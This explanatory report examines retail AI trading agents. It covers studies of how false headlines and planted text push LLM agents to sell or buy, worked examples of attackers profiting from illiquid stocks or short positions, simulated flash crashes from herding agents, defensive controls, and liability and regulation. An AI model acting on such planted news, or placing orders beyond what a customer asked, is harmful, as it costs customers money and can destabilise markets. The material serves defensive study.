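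Some newer models did better, but all of those tested remained vulnerable. On five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed its decision 45% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every false item that the researchers labeled as adversarial, but changed its decision 46% of the time when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines. On those headlines, GPT-4o-mini changed its decision 60% of the time, and the newer GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so 70% and 72% of the time. In Wang and Saxena's other study, three more recent models also sold an entire position after one fake headline. A model can therefore score very well on tests of planted instructions and still trade on false news.

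Dividing the work among several agents helped in some arrangements:

| Arrangement | Attacks that changed the decision |
|---|---|
| One agent | 75% |
| A news analyst, then a risk reviewer, then a trader | 28% |
| Three analysts who report to an aggregator, then a trader | 9% |
| Three analysts who debate, then a trader | 74% |

With an aggregator, the trader received a cautious summary that weighed the false story against price data and other evidence. When the analysts debated, they tended to agree on the false story, which made it look better supported. The test covered only eight stocks. The extra steps also take time, and the price can move in the meantime.

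A more cautious trading policy also reduced the average attack success rate, from 70% to 28% in a separate test, but it gave no protection when the agent was already about to buy. Wang and Saxena propose limiting how much any unconfirmed report can change a portfolio, but they didn't measure how well that works. A simple version would let an agent spend at most $50 based on a report from one source, and at most $200 once an independent source or company filing confirmed it. Two websites that copied the same false post wouldn't count as independent.

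### How an order within every limit can serve an attacker

The person who received Lobstar Wilde's tokens got only 16% of their quoted value because there were too few buyers. Anyone who owns a lot of a thinly traded asset has the same problem, and an agent that buys on good news can be the buyer they need.

Suppose shares in a small company last traded at $5.00, and few people trade them. An attacker who owns several thousand offers some at $5.40 and publishes a false report of a large new contract. An agent with $500 reads the report and places a market order, which buys 92 shares from the attacker for $496.80. When the company denies the report, the best available price is $4.90. The agent sells for $450.80 and the customer loses $46.

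The agent stayed within its balance, bought a permitted type of investment, and did roughly what the customer had asked. A price 8% above the last trade may pass the broker's checks, since prices in such stocks often jump. An approval gate would help only if the customer was suspicious, and a customer who searched for the company might find the same false report.

People already manipulate human investors through what they read. The University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes false financial news as a way to profit from short-term positions, as in a pump-and-dump scheme, where someone promotes a stock they own and then sells it. False news can also be used to profit from a falling price. The people behind a false report about Farmland Partners, a US real estate company, had bet that its share price would fall.

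A whitelist of heavily traded shares is a better control here than a cap on order size. One false post might persuade an agent to buy $200 of Ford, but that purchase would barely affect the price, and an attacker could easily sell Ford shares without it. For smaller companies, software outside the model could require limit orders close to the last price and reject any order that exceeded a small fraction of a normal day's trading. Both rules would also exclude some good investments.

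Wang and Saxena estimate very roughly that an attacker who traded ahead of an agent's forced purchase might make $10, and would need money and a brokerage account to do it. That profit hardly justifies attacking one customer's agent. The attack becomes more worthwhile when the same post reaches thousands of agents, because publishing it costs no more.

### Separating reading from trading

A platform can assign the reading of outside material to an agent that has no order tool and no access to account details. That agent passes its findings to a second agent, which can trade but never sees the original text. If a planted passage takes over the first agent, that agent still can't place an order.

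The protection depends on what the reading agent can pass on. Suppose a customer wants to buy $200 of Ford stock "if the reaction to the recall looks overdone". The reading agent could return a fixed set of fields, such as the date of the recall, the number of vehicles affected and whether Ford has confirmed it. Planted instructions won't fit in a date or a yes-or-no field, but these fields can still contain false information.

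Fixed fields also discard information the developer didn't plan for. The most important fact might be that the fault affects a model Ford no longer sells, but the trading agent would never receive it without a field for it. A free-text summary would solve that problem but could carry planted text to the trading agent. In Wang and Saxena's tests with several agents, the false story appeared in an intermediate agent's output in every run, including runs where the trader didn't act on it.

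Before the agent reads anything, the customer can also approve a plan, such as buying up to $200 of Ford stock today or doing nothing. If software outside the model enforces the plan, planted text can still influence whether the agent buys, but it can't change the stock or raise the limit. But the plan would also prevent the agent from taking a better opportunity, such as buying General Motors stock after its price had fallen for no good reason.

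Platforms can also require approval for any order influenced by outside text. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends human approval for all payments and any use of credentials. If a trading agent needed approval for every order based on outside text, it would need approval for most of the trades that require a language model. The agent could still trade without approval based on prices and account balances, but a conventional trading program can do that too.

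## When many agents trade on the same signal

A false headline that makes one agent sell $200 of Ford stock has almost no effect on the price, but the effect can be large if thousands of agents read it within a few minutes and make the same decision. Agents with enough in common, such as the same model, similar instructions or the same news feed, can do this without copying each other or even knowing that the others exist.

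Brokerage agents already share some models and data sources. Nearly all the broker launches that Finance Magnates counted supported Claude. In the September demonstration that Roberts describes, Robinhood offered a choice of GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. Luna is free until the end of the year, so many customers will probably choose it. Robinhood also gave users free access to the same outside data providers for a limited time.

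Once some agents sell, the falling price can make others sell too. Suppose shares in a small company trade at $10.00. A false report leads one group of agents to sell, which pushes the price down to $9.60. A second group has instructions to sell after a 3% loss, and its sales lower the price to $9.20. A third group then sells because its instructions are to sell after an 8% loss. The second and third groups never read the report, and every agent followed its instructions. The fall ends only when enough buyers decide the shares are cheap.

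Conventional trading programs produced a cascade like this in the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010. A large US fund was selling about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures through a program that set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency trading firms bought many of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. Nearly $1 trillion of market value disappeared within minutes. Share indexes fell about 9% at their lowest point and recovered most of the loss within the hour. Futures prices began to recover after an automatic five-second pause in trading.

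### What published trading agents have in common

Wang and Saxena studied whether language models could cause a similar crash. Their framework, FARSIGHT, rates trading agents on how they handle market stress and attacks. They applied it to the 15 academic designs noted earlier for lacking emergency stops, then tested three models in a simulated market.

The designs rely on similar information. All 15 use past prices, 14 use news and 12 use company filings. Twelve designs were also reported to use models from the GPT-4 family, although some of the released code now supports newer ones. No design both recorded where its news came from and required a second source before acting on it.

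The designs did worst on market stress. Of 60 ratings for anticipating a crash, reacting to it, limiting losses and recovering, 39 were no credit and none were full credit. No credit means only that the paper doesn't describe a control, so a working version might still have one.

For the seven designs with released code, Wang and Saxena had Claude Sonnet 5.5 look for the same controls in the code. The code and paper ratings matched in 39 of 63 cases. The code was rated higher in 21 cases and lower in three, but ten of the higher ratings were due to releases being unable to place orders at all. Claude had also seen the earlier ratings, which may have influenced its own. One of the more serious findings was that two releases run model-written code directly on the owner's computer, so a planted headline could cause much more harm than a bad trade.

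These agents are also slow. TradingAgents, the most widely used of the designs, runs its analysts, researchers and risk managers as separate model calls that pass text to each other. Even in its fastest configuration, it took more than 240 seconds to make one decision. Much of the damage in the 2010 crash happened in less time than that, so such an agent could begin its analysis before a crash and place its order near the bottom.

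### How three models reacted to a false headline

Wang and Saxena tested whether agents with the same information make the same decisions. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Each model responded three times to each of 108 market descriptions, for a total of 324 decisions per model. In each description, the model owned 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase or Exxon Mobil and could buy, sell or hold. The descriptions differed in the recent price change and in whether the position was losing money. Half included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

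| | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold after the false headline | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Behavior without a headline | Never traded | Sold in 89% of cases after a 6% fall if already losing money | Often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if already losing money |

When the models sold in response to the headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna and DeepSeek also sold in most cases when the headline instead announced a weaker profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation.

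Wang and Saxena then tried four hoaxes that had moved real share prices:

| Hoax | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press release about the technology company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

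Luna usually held after the Associated Press tweet and the Pentagon report because they were unconfirmed. It was inconsistent, though, and sold in most cases on the unsourced SEC report.

When the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, Gemini sold only 28% of the time and often identified the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold 96% of the time. Gemini had apparently recognized the event rather than assessing whether the claim was plausible, which wouldn't help it with a new hoax.

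### From 400 decisions to a crash

The simulated market has one stock, with a true value of $100 a share. When the price is below $100, value traders buy 80 shares a second for each dollar of the gap. Each agent owns 300 shares and makes a decision every 240 seconds, at staggered times. Wang and Saxena count a price fall of at least 5% as a flash crash.

If 400 agents all sell within one 240-second cycle, they sell 120,000 shares, or 500 a second. The price stops falling when the value traders buy at the same rate:

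80 × (100 − price) = 500

The solution is a price of $93.75, or $6.25 below the true value. The same calculation works for the study's two other shocks, in which a conventional program sells shares for reasons unrelated to the agents.

| Who sells | Shares per second | Calculated fall | Average deepest fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program selling 120,000 shares over ten minutes | 200 | 2.5% | 2.6% |
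| A program selling 220,000 shares over five minutes, to imitate 2010 | 733 | 9.2% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents after the false headline | 500 | 6.3% | About 9.6% |

The calculation is accurate for the two programs but much too low for the agents, even though it assumes that the headline reaches every agent, when it actually reached about 14 in 15. This is probably because the agents sell in blocks. In a calm market, an order to sell 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. The simulation makes prices up to five times as sensitive when they are volatile, so the same order can lower the price by 60 cents. A few orders close together can push the price well below $93.75 before the value traders catch up.

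Tests with 200 agents support this explanation. With that many agents, the calculated fall is only 3.1%, but more than 90% of runs with DeepSeek's decisions had a flash crash. No run had one when the researchers either removed the extra sensitivity or had each agent split its sale into four orders.

The risk rises sharply with the number of agents. The headline caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, and every run with 300 or more. Prices recovered within minutes, but the agents had already sold their owners' shares. With 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held. An attacker who had sold the stock short before publishing the headline could have profited from the crash without hacking any agents.

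Agents can also worsen a fall they didn't start. With 400 DeepSeek agents in the market, the 2010-sized shock lowered the price by 17.3% instead of 9.2%. With Gemini agents, the price fell by 10.8%. Luna agents had no effect because they never traded on price changes alone.

### Why the exchange's pause didn't start

The study also simulated the Limit Up-Limit Down price bands, which block trades at extreme prices and can pause trading. In the version for large stocks, the price can't fall more than 5% below its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

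The false headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, because the five-minute average used to set the limit fell along with the price. Suppose a share stays at $100 for one minute and then falls steadily to $92 over the next four. Its five-minute average is $96.80, so the lower limit, 5% below that, is $91.96. The share has lost 8% without reaching the limit. If it had dropped to $92 in a few seconds, it would have hit a limit near $95.

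The rule still limited some of the largest moves. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell 8.2% after the headline, somewhat less than without the rule. The 2010-sized shock did trigger pauses, about two per run, but the agents still deepened the fall from 9.2% to 12.9%. Their orders queued during each pause, so some of the selling was only delayed.

### Halting the agents

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that work outside the model. An automatic halt blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within a minute. Hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% and from holding more than 300 shares. The last control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

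The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents:

| Controls | False headline | 120,000-share program | 2010-sized shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Halt and loss limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

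Requiring a second source prevents a crash caused by a false headline but does nothing when agents react to prices. When the check failed for a random half of the 400 agents, a false headline still caused a crash in 88% of runs. The halt worked against all three shocks because it doesn't depend on why the agents are selling.

The loss limits stop an agent from trading but don't sell its shares. When the researchers replaced the limits with stop-loss orders, which sell automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. Each wave of sales pushed more agents past their thresholds. A stop-loss order can protect one customer, but if many customers set theirs at similar levels, the orders can cause the fall they are meant to guard against.

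An agent that stops trading keeps its shares, which isn't always good for the customer. The simulation favors holding because the price eventually returns to the share's true value. The researchers also tested a true report that lowered that value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' sales pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners did worse than if they had held their shares. But a customer whose agent stops trading early in a real company's collapse could lose much more than 3%.

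The halt also interrupts normal trading. In this quiet market, its threshold is a fall of roughly 20 cents, so two agents selling within a minute could trigger it. In calm periods, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times an hour and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. A higher threshold reduced these false alarms and still prevented most of the damage. But the tests applied the controls to every agent. If only one broker adopted them, agents at other brokers could still crash the price.

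### Which assumptions matter most

Wang and Saxena repeated the headline test with DeepSeek's decisions under different assumptions. These changes made the most difference or, in the case of mixed models, surprisingly little:

| Change | Crashes with 200 agents | Crashes with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Three models mixed | 92% | 100% |
| Five types of investor, such as savers and day traders | 4% | 100% |
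| The headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |

Mixing the three models hardly helped, because all of them usually sell on this headline. Using different types of investor helped more, but doubling the number of agents canceled out the benefit. Varying the agents' timing was the most effective change, though crashes returned in 97% of runs with 600 agents.

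Real agents aren't synchronized, so the test with varied timing is probably the most realistic. Their schedules could still lead many of them to act at about the same time. Roberts describes Robinhood's Loops as able to check the market every morning. Many customers would probably choose a time just before or after the opening.

Faster agents made price shocks worse. When DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the 2010-sized shock lowered the price by 35.9% because more agents sold during the fall. A quicker model therefore wouldn't fix the problem caused by slow decisions.

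The main simulation reused decisions from the earlier tests instead of asking a model each time. As a check, the researchers let Luna make live decisions during the ten minutes after the headline. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine of ten runs, the same as with reused decisions. The results for price changes alone are less certain because they depend on only nine answers for each market condition. When the researchers resampled those answers, the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the smaller sell program into a crash ranged from 0% to 100%.

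The number of agents needed also depends on how heavily people trade the stock. The simulated share behaves like a thinly traded one, where selling $12 million over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. In markets two, five and ten times as deep, the number of agents needed for a crash rose roughly in proportion. The study describes a mechanism that could cause a crash, but the figure of 400 agents isn't an estimate for any particular stock.

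### Other evidence that models trade alike

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured similarity more directly. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that the gap between price and value could explain. The remaining parts were correlated across models, and more so for more capable ones. Being from the same company made no clear difference. The comparison used 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so its statistical tests probably overstate the certainty.

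This correlation limits the benefit of using many models. If each model's unexplained trading has variance σ² and the average correlation between models is ρ, the variance of the average across N models is:

(1 − ρ) × σ² / N + ρ × σ²

Adding models shrinks the first term but not the second. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 however many models are used. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore reduce the variance only about as much as two independent ones.

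Agreement among agents can also make prices more accurate. In a simulated market where language models received accurate information, prices stayed closer to the share's true value as the models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The benefit disappeared when every model received eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on the lower value. The average pricing error was then five to seven times as large with only language models trading as with only random traders. The comments resembled coordinated deception more than ordinary bad news.

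Thousands of agents that ignore other traders can still sell at the same moment if they all read the same report. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their input. These results are compatible because the Federal Reserve tested whether models follow other traders.

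### What the Bank of England warned about

In her speech *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that agents could amplify volatility in stressed markets if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She asked whether markets need safeguards, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across the whole market "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown".

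Wang and Saxena describe the speech as a warning that agents could trigger such a meltdown, but Breeden's wording was more conditional. She said trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though this could change quickly. Her remarks on trading didn't address retail customers' agents separately.

In the Bank for International Settlements' *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank is working with BIS and Germany's central bank to observe language models acting as portfolio managers in a simulated market. Breeden said the researchers want to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. In November, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

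### Why small accounts and varied strategies may limit the effect

Most retail agents have too little money to cause a crash like the simulated one. Each simulated agent owned $30,000 of a single stock. Robinhood's agent accounts held about $250 million in October, or roughly $1,700 each if there were 150,000 of them. About 7,200 average accounts would have to put all their money in the same stock to match the $12 million held by 400 simulated agents.

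Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents, enough to crash a market five times as deep, would be about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts. But at $30,000 each, they would hold $45 million, which is 18% of the money in all of Robinhood's agent accounts. Counting accounts instead of money makes the risk look much closer than it is.

If 7,500 agents each sold $200 of Ford stock, they would sell about 117,000 shares. This would have a tiny effect on the price, because Ford's trading volume is typically tens of millions of shares a day. The same $1.5 million of sales could cause a steep fall in the share price of a small company that few people trade, which is one more reason to keep agents out of such stocks.

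Customers also have different goals, so some agents will buy what others are selling. One agent may buy a fund every Monday while another trades options on earnings reports, and many only do research. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports that more personalized strategies and better risk management could reduce herding. The simulations only partly support this, since variety among investors made a crash less likely with 200 agents but not with 400. Accounts that can't borrow or sell short also limit the damage, because an agent can sell only shares the account already holds.

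These limits depend on how people use agents today. The number of agent accounts at Robinhood more than doubled between July and late September. Professional firms control far more money than retail customers, and if they let similar models place large orders, the small size of retail accounts will do little to limit the risk.

Brokers could already measure herding from their own order records. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study that had measured it in live agents, although a standard method exists. The method compares the share of traders buying a stock with the average share of buyers across all stocks, then subtracts the difference expected by chance. Suppose 100 agents trade a stock in one day and only 20 buy it, while the average share of buyers across all stocks is 50%. The gap is 30 percentage points, and subtracting the roughly four points expected by chance leaves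 26. A result that large, repeated across many stocks and days, would be strong evidence that agents were trading in the same direction. To find out whether shared models were responsible, the broker would also have to compare agents with customers who traded the same stocks by hand.

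## Who bears the loss and what regulators require

When an agent places an order its customer never wanted, the loss appears first in the customer's account. Suppose again that a customer asks for $200 of Ford stock and the agent buys $2,000. Ford falls 10% before the customer notices. Selling the extra $1,800 of stock brings in $1,620, so the mistake has cost $180. The seller keeps the money from the original trade because it was made at the market price. To get the $180 back, the customer needs a claim against one of the companies involved.

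### Four parties and a $180 loss

Whether the customer has a claim depends largely on what turned $200 into $2,000.

| Cause | Company the customer might pursue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The customer typed an extra zero | None | The agent did what the customer asked |
| The model misread the amount | The model's developer | The terms warn of errors, and the model may not repeat the mistake |
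| The agent platform sent the order ten times | The platform | The customer needs the platform's logs to prove it |
| The broker skipped an approval that its own setting required | The broker | The customer has to show that the setting was on |

The claim in the last row is the strongest, because the broker failed to do what it had promised. Otherwise, a broker that receives a valid order from an authorized connection is supposed to carry it out. It must seek good terms for the trade and run the checks in the market access rule, but neither duty requires it to know that the customer wanted $200.

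If the customer uses ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the platform and the model's developer. Its 2025 consumer terms capped its liability at $100 or the fees paid over the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For a customer who had paid $20 a month for a year, the cap would be $240. That would cover this loss but not the loss of a $5,000 account. The customer would also first have to show that OpenAI was liable.

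A customer who uses a broker's built-in agent may have no contract with the model's developer. For example, Anthropic supplied the model for Robinhood's employee test under an agreement with Robinhood. A customer without such a contract would have to pursue the broker for any loss, and the broker could then try to recover the money from its supplier.

### What the 2026 terms say

Finder reviewed the disclosures of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five place the risk of investment decisions on the customer. Interactive Brokers does the same. The table compares four providers:

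| Provider | Who is responsible for a bad order | How the provider describes its own role |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | The customer assumes all risk for the agent's orders | It doesn't control, supervise, monitor, recommend or audit the agents |
| Interactive Brokers | The client is responsible for every order the account submits | It doesn't control the AI platform or give investment advice through it |
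| Public | The customer alone decides whether a strategy is suitable and checks the instructions before activation | It keeps the agent's actions inside its own brokerage system |
| SoFi, through the trading service Composer | The customer makes the final decision on every trade | Composer doesn't recommend or monitor investments unless it agrees to in writing |

Robinhood seems to have written its disclosures for agents that customers bring from elsewhere. Its *Put institutional power to work* advertises agents that customers create inside the app, but the disclosures on the same page still describe connecting "a third-party AI agent". The statement that Robinhood doesn't control or supervise the agent fits ChatGPT well but is much harder to apply to an agent whose tools, memory and trading connection Robinhood operates. The employee agreement addressed this by calling the agent a "first-party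 experience" while attributing its output to the outside model.

Customers still bear the risk when they approve each order themselves. Robinhood also offers Cortex Assistant, a chat tool that fills in order tickets but can't trade until the customer taps a confirmation button. Its February 2026 agreement makes the customer responsible for checking the ticket and excludes Robinhood's liability for indirect damages, which under the agreement include investment losses. A customer who confirmed a $2,000 order may have a weaker claim than one who never saw the order.

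Customers may accept such terms without noticing. Under CrossTrade's *AI Trading Agents Disclaimer* (2026), customers of the trading service agree to the terms by connecting an AI client. Robinhood's *Crypto Customer Agreement* has a broader clause that doesn't mention AI. It says giving any third party access to the account is "solely at my risk".

### Why SIPC doesn't cover a bad trade

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) helps customers when a member US brokerage fails and their cash or securities are missing. Congress created the nonprofit in 1970. According to Finder, it covers up to $500,000 per customer, including at most $250,000 in cash.

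In the Ford example, the broker is solvent and the account holds the 156.25 shares the agent bought, but they are worth less than the agent paid. SIPC doesn't cover a fall in an investment's value or claims about bad advice. If the broker later failed and the shares were missing, SIPC would try to restore the shares or their value at that time, but it wouldn't refund the earlier $180 loss.

SIPC doesn't cover Robinhood's crypto business. If that business and Robinhood's brokerage both failed, a customer whose agent holds both shares and crypto could have protection for only the shares.

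### What a disclaimer can and can't settle

A broker can't use a disclaimer to remove its duties under the Securities Exchange Act or the rules under it, including FINRA's, even if the customer clicks "I agree". Section 29(a) of the act voids any contract term that makes a customer waive compliance with the act or those rules. But that section doesn't create duties, so the customer still has to identify one that the broker broke.

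US brokers' customer agreements generally require arbitration of disputes, meaning that arbitrators decide the case instead of a court. Robinhood's agreement with its testers does too. Arbitrators often give no reasons for their decisions, which don't bind later panels. Contested cases commonly take more than a year, so it is probably too early for a ruling on this year's agent accounts. Without a ruling, the disclaimers show only what the companies would argue in a dispute.

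Two older rulings on automated systems suggest possible arguments. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered trades in which B2C2's program had sold ether at about 250 times the market rate after a fault at the Quoine exchange. Quoine reversed the trades, and the court held that doing so broke its contract with B2C2. To decide whether anyone had knowingly exploited a mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. That approach is less helpful for a language model, since nobody wrote the rule that produced the order.

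In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for false information about fares that its website's chatbot gave a customer. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A customer could cite the case against a broker whose built-in agent gave false information, although it wouldn't bind a US arbitrator. The case would be much less useful against a broker that only received orders from the customer's own software.

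### When an agent's choice becomes advice

US brokers owe stricter duties when they recommend an investment than when they only carry out an order. Under Regulation Best Interest, a broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when making a recommendation. To decide whether a message is a recommendation, the SEC looks at the circumstances, including whether the message is a "call to action" and how closely it is tailored to the customer. Investment advisers, who advise on securities for pay, owe their clients a broader duty and generally have to register.

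The same agent can do very different things under these tests:

| Instruction | Who chooses the investment | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|
| "Buy $200 of Ford stock" | The customer | An ordinary order |
| "Which car maker should I buy?" | The agent proposes and the customer decides | A recommendation |
| "Build a portfolio of car makers and rebalance it" | The agent | An adviser managing an account |

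It is harder to say who would count as making the recommendation. Robinhood classifies an agent account as self-directed and tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours". That position is fairly strong when the customer brings their own agent. The customer chose the model, wrote the instructions and put money in the account, while Robinhood received only tool calls. If every connected program counted as the broker's adviser, the broker would have to vouch for software it had never seen.

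Robinhood suggests that customers tell an agent to read news and industry reports and build a portfolio of "little-known tickers across the AI supply chain". The customer chooses only the theme, so the agent has to choose the companies. A person paid to do this would usually need to register as an investment adviser. Robinhood also offers managed portfolios through Robinhood Strategies, which is a registered investment adviser. A customer could therefore give much the same goal to two Robinhood services and be owed an adviser's duties by only one of them.

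Hosting the agent strengthens the case for treating its proposals as the broker's, especially when the agent's memory tailors them to each customer. Robinhood could still argue that the customer sets the strategy and an outside model generates the output. Whether the proposals count as the broker's may also depend on whether approvals are turned on. Brokers can give some advice without registering as advisers, but the SEC said in 2019 that this exception doesn't cover unlimited discretion over a customer's account. If an agent's choices count as the broker's, an agent with unlimited discretion to trade could fall outside the exception.

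A model's developer might also need to register as an investment adviser, since customers pay for a service that can recommend particular shares. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that publishers of impersonal investment newsletters don't have to register. An answer based on a customer's balances and retirement plans is personal, unlike a newsletter or a general answer about car makers.

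### The House Democrats' letter to the SEC

Foster and Sherman (2026) put these questions to SEC chairman Paul Atkins in a letter on June 23. *Foster, Sherman Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading* (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, 2026) lists eight House Democrats as signers, but the published copy of the letter shows seven.

In the letter, the members dispute that a broker can avoid its duties by calling an agent a third-party tool. They argue that customers trade through a registered broker and reasonably expect the usual protections. They also write that AI companies have "operated largely outside the securities regulatory framework" while their systems make or enable investment decisions.

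Most of the argument consists of 13 questions. Several concern whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties, when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether either would have to act in the customer's best interest. Others concern whether the SEC approved any of these products in advance, and whether it requires controls such as funding limits, order caps and approvals. The last is whether the SEC has enough legal authority or needs new legislation.

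The members also raise a conflict of interest that an accurate order record wouldn't reveal. A model's training data might favor certain companies or products. If an agent kept choosing Ford over similar car makers for that reason, every order could match the customer's instruction and still reflect a bias the customer didn't know about. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts in technology that brokers and advisers use to influence investors, but it withdrew them in June 2025. The letter asks the SEC to return to the subject.

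The members requested answers by July 31. The blog post *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026) found no public reply as of August 13. It notes that the letter had no legal force and that agencies sometimes answer members of Congress privately, so the lack of a public reply is weak evidence of the SEC's views.

According to the same post, Atkins addressed AI agents in a May speech and said regulated firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy. That principle covers a broker that builds its own agent. It is less clear who "deploys" an agent when the broker provides the account, another company provides the model, and the customer connects them. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (2026), Atkins praised the SEC's gradual approach to electronic trading in the late 1990s, which began with case-by-case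 letters. The SEC could treat agents similarly and leave the general question open for years.

SEC examiners can still look at individual firms. Their priorities for 2027 include new reviews of brokers' compliance with Regulation Best Interest (Almazora, 2026, *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*). Examiners could check whether a particular broker's agent makes recommendations, but their findings usually stay private.

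### What FINRA requires and what it suggests

FINRA publishes an annual report on the compliance problems it sees at brokers. Each report describes existing rules alongside practices firms might adopt, but only the rules are binding.

The 2026 edition of FINRA's *Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) was the first with a section on generative AI. It says FINRA's rules apply to AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110, for example, requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The report also lists risks specific to agents, including acting beyond the user's authority, taking steps that are hard to trace and lacking specialist knowledge.

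FINRA's advice on agents is optional. Firms "may wish to consider" how to track an agent's actions, where to involve a person and how to restrict what the agent can do. The advice is addressed to firms "exploring and developing" agents. That description doesn't fit a broker whose customer connects ChatGPT to an account.

Some firms may also use their own agents to trade. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reports that firms were looking at agents that could create strategies and execute orders with varying amounts of human oversight.

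FINRA published its 2027 report on December 7, 2026. The share of member firms that reported using generative AI had doubled in a year to 25% (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The suggested safeguards for agents include detailed logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts.

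The last suggestion could easily pass for a ban on the products that Robinhood and Interactive Brokers sell. It is a suggested practice, and in Almazora's account it follows figures on firms' own use of AI. The natural reading is that a broker shouldn't let an agent that summarizes its emails also place orders or change customers' addresses. The three kinds of agent need separate treatment:

| Agent | Does the suggestion apply? | What binds the broker anyway |
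|---|---|---|
| A broker's internal assistant | Yes, as a suggestion | Supervision, recordkeeping and data protection rules |
| A broker's built-in agent for customers | Unclear, because the firm runs it but the customer directs it | The same rules, plus the duties that come with any recommendation |
| A customer's own agent | Probably not | Supervision of the account and checks on its orders |

A broker that ignores the suggestion hasn't necessarily broken a rule. But if its internal agent sold a customer's shares by mistake, FINRA could ask why the agent had access to the order system, and the firm couldn't justify that access just by saying the suggestion was voluntary.

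The second and third rows also differ under FINRA's expectations for outside vendors. A firm has to supervise work it outsources, and FINRA suggests checking how vendors use generative AI. These expectations seem to cover the company that supplies the model for a broker's built-in agent, but not an AI company the customer chose, even if both agents run on the same model.

### How the UK and the EU differ

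The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, requires brokers to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm, even if the broker never recommended an investment. If a broker turned approvals off by default and customers' agents then made many accidental purchases, the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), could ask whether the broker should have foreseen the harm. The duty doesn't guarantee customers against losses, and they can't sue over a breach. They can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, whose decisions bind the broker if the customer accepts them.

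In January 2026, the FCA opened a review led by Sheldon Mills into how AI could change retail financial services, including through agents that act for consumers. Mills was due to report to the FCA's board that summer. Any recommendations won't bind brokers until the FCA turns them into rules or guidance. Interactive Brokers says it plans to offer autonomous trading to eligible UK clients, so the existing duty may soon apply to accounts in which agents trade without approval.

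In the EU, a firm that gives personal recommendations or manages portfolios at its own discretion needs authorization and must check that its choices suit the client. The European Securities and Markets Authority said in 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. The EU's AI Act adds little here because its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but not share trading.

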